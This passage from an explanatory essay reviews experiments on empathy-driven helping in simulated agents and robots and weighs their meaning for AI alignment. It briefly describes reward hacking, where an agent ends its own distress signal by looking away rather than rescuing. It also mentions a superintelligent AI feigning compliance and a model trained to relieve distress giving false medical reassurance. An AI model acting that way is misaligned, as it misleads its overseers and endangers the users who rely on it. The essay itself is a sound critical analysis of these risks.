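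Agent A checks for a real danger by taking agent B's perspective and considering whether the things around agent B resemble those that once distressed agent A. If they do not, agent A ignores the red. With this check, deceived rescues fell to zero, and agent A reached its goal every time. Agent B still kept wandering into danger in these trials, so the false alarms, and not the repeated accidents alone, seem to have caused most of the earlier failures. Real rescues fell from 124 to 12, largely because a trial ends when agent A reaches its goal, and the trials were now much shorter.

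Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the defence worked because the deception was "unsophisticated and easy to detect". Agent B could change its colour but could not fake a danger beside it. The defence may also lead an agent to ignore a partner with an unfamiliar or hidden injury, because the agent believes distress only when it can see the cause and has experienced that cause itself. The experiment did not measure this risk, and the researchers report how often agent A helped but not how often it failed to answer a genuine call for help.

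### The robots

The robot demonstration tests only the first part of the model, the association between one's own distress and another's. It used two Nao robots, one blue and one red. The blue robot first moved its arm freely, which the researchers defined as its normal state. A person then bent the arm by force, which put the robot into a simulated state of injury and pain. After the blue robot had learned this connection, a person bent the red robot's arm, and the blue robot called out "Stop it!"

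The researchers fed the red robot's joint signals directly into the part of the blue robot's network that normally received its own. The blue robot therefore got the same kind of input as when it was injured itself, and did not have to recognise the injury by sight. Recognising another's pain by sight is a much harder problem, and the researchers list vision-based emotion recognition among the technologies still to be added. Helping consisted only of making the call. The blue robot had no task to interrupt and lost nothing by speaking, so the demonstration does not extend the finding about help that requires sacrifice to robots.

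### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares the full model with the same spiking network given an ordinary bonus for helping. In the rescue task, the researchers could keep agent A's decision network and distress flag but replace the dopamine signal with a fixed bonus whenever agent B turned from red to green. The bonus would equal the average empathic reward at a given empathy level. If agent A then rescued agent B just as often, the rescues would show that this learner responds to any large enough reward for helping, whatever its source. If agent A rescued agent B less often or learned more slowly, the rise and fall of the dopamine signal would be contributing something that a plain bonus does not.

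Bussmann and colleagues included a control of this kind in 2019. They compared empathic DQN with an ordinary DQN that had a hand-written penalty of 100 points for harming the cat, averaging five runs of each method, and the penalty also reduced harm. In the snowdrift game, the corresponding control would be a DQN that received the spiking model's empathic reward, which would separate the reward's effect from the learner's.

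Zhao and colleagues do not report how many times they trained each method from scratch. Learners of this kind can behave differently after different random starts, so a single run per method could misrank two methods with similar results. The spiking model and the prosocial agents differ by about 1.8 drifts, which is less than the prosocial agents' standard deviation of 2.27. The researchers do not specify whether that standard deviation describes variation between episodes or between training runs. The spiking model's results at zero and at high empathy differ by about eight drifts, which is much less likely to be an accident of one run.

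## What does the result say about aligning AI with human values?

Aligning an AI system means getting it to act on human values, including in situations its designers did not foresee. Zhao and colleagues argue that rules cannot cover every moral situation, but that shared distress moves an agent to help without a rule. Built-in empathy should therefore still work in situations that no rule covers.

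Zhao and colleagues argue that the ethical rewards earlier researchers wrote for small test worlds, such as "Cake or Death" and "Burning Room", suit only the tasks they were written for. They also reject two more flexible methods. The first is to learn values from human behaviour, which may pick up society's moral biases. The second is to balance several goals, often by adding them up with weights. They consider this a poor way to handle real conflicts of value, although their own total reward is also a weighted sum.

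Empathy can probably fail in unfamiliar situations too. Agent A helps when it sees red, so it would ignore a partner that showed distress by falling silent, unless it had already learned that sign from its own experience. It does have an advantage over an agent with the rule "walk to the rescue square", because its reward specifies an outcome, the end of distress, and leaves it to find the means. A plain bonus for turning agent B green would have the same advantage, but the experiments didn't include that comparison.

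A critic could add that the empathic reward is itself a rule that the designers wrote, since they chose the signal and its weight. A defender could reply that evolution shaped human empathy without making it any less a person's own. That is a fair answer to a complaint about the word "intrinsic", but if the designers choose the wrong signal or weight, agent A still has no deeper concern for agent B that could correct the mistake.

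### Knowing about a need and having a stake in it

Other experiments help to show whether agents must share another's feelings to help it, or whether any stake in its welfare is enough. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, built agents that must keep their energy near a set point, much as a body regulates its temperature. An agent's "drive" measures how far its energy is from that point, and the agent earns reward when its drive falls. The simplest world is modelled on capuchin monkeys that share food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and can either eat it or pass it to another, the Partner, which cannot reach any.

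The researchers compared four versions of the Possessor. One neither saw the Partner's energy nor had any stake in it. Another could see it, which the researchers call cognitive empathy. A third could not see it, but the Partner's drive counted towards its own with a weight of 0.5:

total drive = own drive + 0.5 × Partner's drive

They call this affective empathy. The fourth version had both.

Only the two versions with a stake learned to share. The researchers then moved the task to a row of five squares, with the food at one end and the Partner trapped at the other. They also made it more realistic by giving each agent an outward expression of its energy. The Possessor learned from its own states which expression went with which energy level, and used this knowledge to read the Partner. An episode ended when either agent's energy moved too far from the set point. The figures are averages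 over 20 runs with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| Possessor | Steps both agents survived |
|---|---|
| Sees the Partner's need only | 356 ± 29 |
| Has a stake in it only | 2,147 ± 558 |
| Sees it and has a stake, using the raw expression | 2,625 ± 499 |
| Sees it and has a stake, using the decoded energy level | 2,812 ± 368 |

An agent in this world loses 0.003 units of energy per step and dies when its energy reaches −1. Without food, a Partner starting at the set point of zero would last about 333 steps, so the Possessors that only saw its need did almost nothing for it.

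Possessors that could see the Partner's hunger but had no stake in it predictably failed to help. Yoshida and Man show that in the simplest world, eating is always the best choice for the Possessor's own energy, whether or not it can see that the Partner is hungry. The experiment is therefore good evidence that knowledge without a stake does not produce help, but weak evidence that affective empathy is better than cognitive empathy, because the researchers gave only the "affective" agents a reason to help. Among Possessors with a stake in the simplest world, those that could not see the Partner fed it indiscriminately, while those that could see it passed food more often when it was hungry. On the row of squares, the confidence intervals overlap too much to show that seeing the need also prolonged survival.

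Yoshida and Man also tried an open field in which either agent could have an accident and need feeding before it could move again. A selfish agent might have helped there in the hope of a returned favour, but agents without a stake in the other's welfare still did not learn to help. This is partly because each agent had an accident about once in 2,000 steps and the agents discounted future reward by 1 per cent per step, so a favour that far ahead was worth almost nothing. The result fits Zhao and colleagues' view that self-interested motives for helping, such as the hope of future cooperation, are fragile.

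If having a stake is what matters, cognitive empathy should also work once it affects the reward. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), a team from Zeng's group that includes Zhao, tested such a design in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*. Their task is based on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent can smash vats. It earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for each step, but the task gives no points for a rescue.

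The agent's concern for the trapped person comes from imagination. It invents a set of random reward functions and learns, by moving around, how much of each imaginary reward it could collect from any position. If it climbs into a vat it stays stuck, so it learns that being in a vat is bad for almost any goal. Before acting, it puts itself in the other person's position and compares the action with doing nothing:

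empathy term = average of [Q(other's state, action) − Q(other's state, no action)]

Q is the value it expects under one of the imaginary rewards. Smashing an occupied vat raises that value because the person inside can move again. The researchers also tested a penalty for reducing the agent's own imagined prospects, which discourages needless damage. The agents rescued the trapped person in these percentages of episodes at the end of training:

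| Layout | Task reward only | With damage penalty | With empathy term | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vat on the shortest path | 98.7 | 0.3 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Vat to one side | 0 | 0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Vats in a C shape | 0.3 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| Smash and detour | 3.5 | 0 | 100 | 99.7 |

When the vat blocked its path, the agent with only the task reward made nearly as many rescues as the agents with the empathy term. It was taking a shortcut, and the person inside happened to benefit, so a high rescue rate alone is little evidence of why an agent helps.

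The damage penalty ended those accidental rescues. An agent that only avoids breaking things leaves the child in the vat, which supports Zhao and colleagues' complaint about rules better than anything in their own experiments. The empathy term was not enough by itself either. In a layout with a vat and no people, agents with only that term smashed the vat almost every time, while agents with both terms left it standing in 99.2 per cent of cases.

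Tong and colleagues got good results with both an ordinary neural network and a spiking one, so this kind of helping does not depend on brain-like units. It does not depend on shared feeling either, as Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, also found. Their agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets nothing. An agent gives its partner's points a weight of λ and its own a weight of 1 − λ. If it expects its partner to cooperate with probability p, cooperating costs it p + 1 points and gains its partner 4 − p. It therefore does better, by its own weighting, to cooperate when

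λ × (4 − p) > (1 − λ) × (p + 1), or λ > (p + 1) / 5

Since p cannot exceed 1, a λ above 0.4 favours cooperation whatever the partner does. In the simulations, pairs with equal weights cooperated in about half of all rounds at a λ of 0.4 and in more than 80 per cent at 0.5. Agents that learned to predict their partners but had a λ of zero mostly defected.

The same inequality explains why an empathic agent can be exploited. When the researchers paired an agent with a weight of 0.6 with one at zero, the first kept cooperating while the second kept defecting and scored 5 points more per round. Better prediction did not help the exploited agent, because its weight was fixed. Zhao and colleagues' highly empathic agents similarly cleared snow for idle partners and answered false alarms.

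In all these experiments, agents helped reliably once their objective included another's welfare. Shared distress is one way to include it, but none of the experiments shows that it works better than the alternatives.

### Is relieving shared distress altruism?

Psychologists have long asked whether people who help are trying to benefit someone else or to feel better themselves. *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (Batson, 2009) defines empathic concern as an emotion directed at someone in need, such as sympathy or tenderness. In Batson's view, it produces a desire for the other person's welfare as an end in itself. Personal distress is alarm or upset felt for oneself, and helping is only one way to get rid of it. Agent A's circuit models personal distress, since it learns to restore its own dopamine.

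To tell the two motives apart, Batson varied how easily people could stop watching someone who seemed to be in pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes a 1981 experiment in which students watched a woman called Elaine apparently receiving electric shocks. The broadcast was presented as live but was a recording, and Elaine was working with the researchers. After two trials, the students could offer to take Elaine's place. Some were free to leave if they refused, while others would have to watch eight more trials. To vary empathy, the researchers showed each student a questionnaire that made Elaine's values look either very similar to the student's own or very different.

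If the students only wanted to end their own discomfort, those who could leave should have helped less. They did when their empathy was low, but students with high empathy tended to help even if they could walk out. Batson's team found the same pattern with other victims and other ways of arranging an escape. But when they described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful", even highly empathic students helped less if they could leave. That result is compatible with altruism, since a person can care about Elaine and still care more about avoiding severe pain.

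Martin Hoffman and Harvey Hornstein raised a more serious objection in 1991. A student who feels strongly for Elaine may expect to keep thinking about her after leaving. Helping would then be the only real escape, so even a selfish student would help. The Elaine experiment cannot rule this out, because students who left the room could still remember her.

Agent A has no such memory. Its dopamine recovers whenever its negative-emotion neurons stop firing, whatever the cause. If it could turn its sensor away from agent B, or paint agent B green, it would get the same relief as from a rescue, probably in fewer steps. A reward-maximising agent would learn the quicker method. Researchers call this exploitation of loopholes in a reward function "reward hacking". *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (Wyrick, 2025) includes it among the main risks of misaligned AI.

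The rescue task gives agent A neither option. The snowdrift game with restricted views comes closer, because an agent could lose sight of a distressed partner by walking away. Zhao and colleagues report how much snow those agents cleared, but not whether they avoided one another. Yoshida and Man's Possessor also had no escape, because the simulation always gave it the Partner's state or expression.

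Some philosophers would still accept learned helping as a kind of altruism. Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, consider where a desire for another's welfare came from as well as what it aims at. If an organism has that desire because it was rewarded for it, they call this "non-classical" altruism, which has a selfish source but still counts as altruism. Agent A would qualify only if it had an actual desire for agent B's welfare, and its training gives it just a tendency to make moves that end its own distress signal. For safety, whether agent A would keep helping if it found an easier way to end that signal matters more than whether its behavior is called altruism.

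### What shared distress leaves out

Even an agent that never avoided the sight of another's distress could distribute its help badly. Wyrick's review draws on Jean Decety and Jason Cowell, who argue that emotional sharing, concern and perspective-taking motivate people to care for others. Wyrick also warns that affective empathy can lead people to favour their own group, and that another's pain can overwhelm them so much that they protect themselves instead of helping. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge the bias towards relatives and group members. Batson's experiment depended on a related bias, because the students felt more for Elaine when she seemed to share their values, although the shocks were the same.

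Similarity is also built into the artificial versions. Agent A understands red because it turns red itself, and the two Nao robots had the same joints. Yoshida and Man gave both agents the same link between energy and expression, and Tong and colleagues assumed that the world works in much the same way for the agent and the person in the vat. Assuming similarity is reasonable when the agents are nearly identical, but doubtful between a machine and a person, because a machine that has never been hungry or bereaved has no state of its own to match the person's.

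Distress is also an imperfect guide to what is good for someone. An agent that felt a child's fear at the clinic might stop the injection, and it would do nothing for a person calmly walking towards an unnoticed danger. Tong and colleagues' method partly avoids this problem because it measures what a person is able to do, and someone trapped in a vat has few options whether or not they look upset. But it gives every imaginary goal equal weight, so it could not distinguish a prisoner from someone who has locked the door to be alone.

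Human values also include more than relieving suffering. Zhao and colleagues place their model within Moral Foundations Theory, in which moral intuitions draw on several evolved concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They claim to model only care. An agent with no sense of fairness might help whoever showed the most distress, even if someone who showed less needed help more.

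### From small agents to language models

Most of today's prominent AI systems are language models, and none of these studies tested one. Zhao and colleagues' tiny model only chooses moves on a grid. Wyrick's master's dissertation at the University of Bath is closer to ordinary machine learning, but it also used simple networks. Wyrick trained them on a cooperative game called *Frog and Toad*, then compared their internal activity when they were in distress with their activity when the other player was.

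Wyrick found that shared patterns, similar to those of mirror neurons, emerged when the network was a suitable size and the game linked the players' outcomes. These patterns supported cooperative behaviour and emerged without being built in, whereas Zhao and colleagues designed their mirror circuit. But Wyrick argues that a network with too much capacity can memorise each situation separately and never needs a shared pattern. If so, the result may not apply to very large models, although their varied training data might create the same pressure to reuse what they have learned.

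Wyrick's argument for trying anyway is that a superintelligent AI could pretend to follow external rules while pursuing harmful aims, and that built-in empathy would give it a reason of its own to behave well. Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio (2021), in *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy*, write, "All machines by default are psychopaths." They imagine an AI that averts human extinction by releasing a virus that sterilises half the population. The plan might be justified on grounds of total welfare, but most people would recoil from it when they pictured it happening to their own family.

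These advocates disagree about which kind of empathy AI needs. Wyrick believes that ethics without affective empathy could remain a performance. Gonier and colleagues think the essential part is accurately understanding how actions affect other people's feelings, and they doubt that automatic imitation matters much for moral decisions. The experiments with small agents favour neither side, since the agents helped when either kind of empathy was part of their reward.

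The experiments also do not show that empathy would be harder to fake than obedience. A system able to feign compliance could presumably feign concern, and none of these agents could do either. The more immediate difficulty is choosing what to reward. Developers already train language models on people's ratings of their answers, so they could add a reward for signs that a user feels better. But if a user wrote in fear about a lump under the skin, telling them it is probably nothing would relieve their visible distress faster than urging them to see a doctor, and a model trained to relieve distress would learn to give that reassurance.
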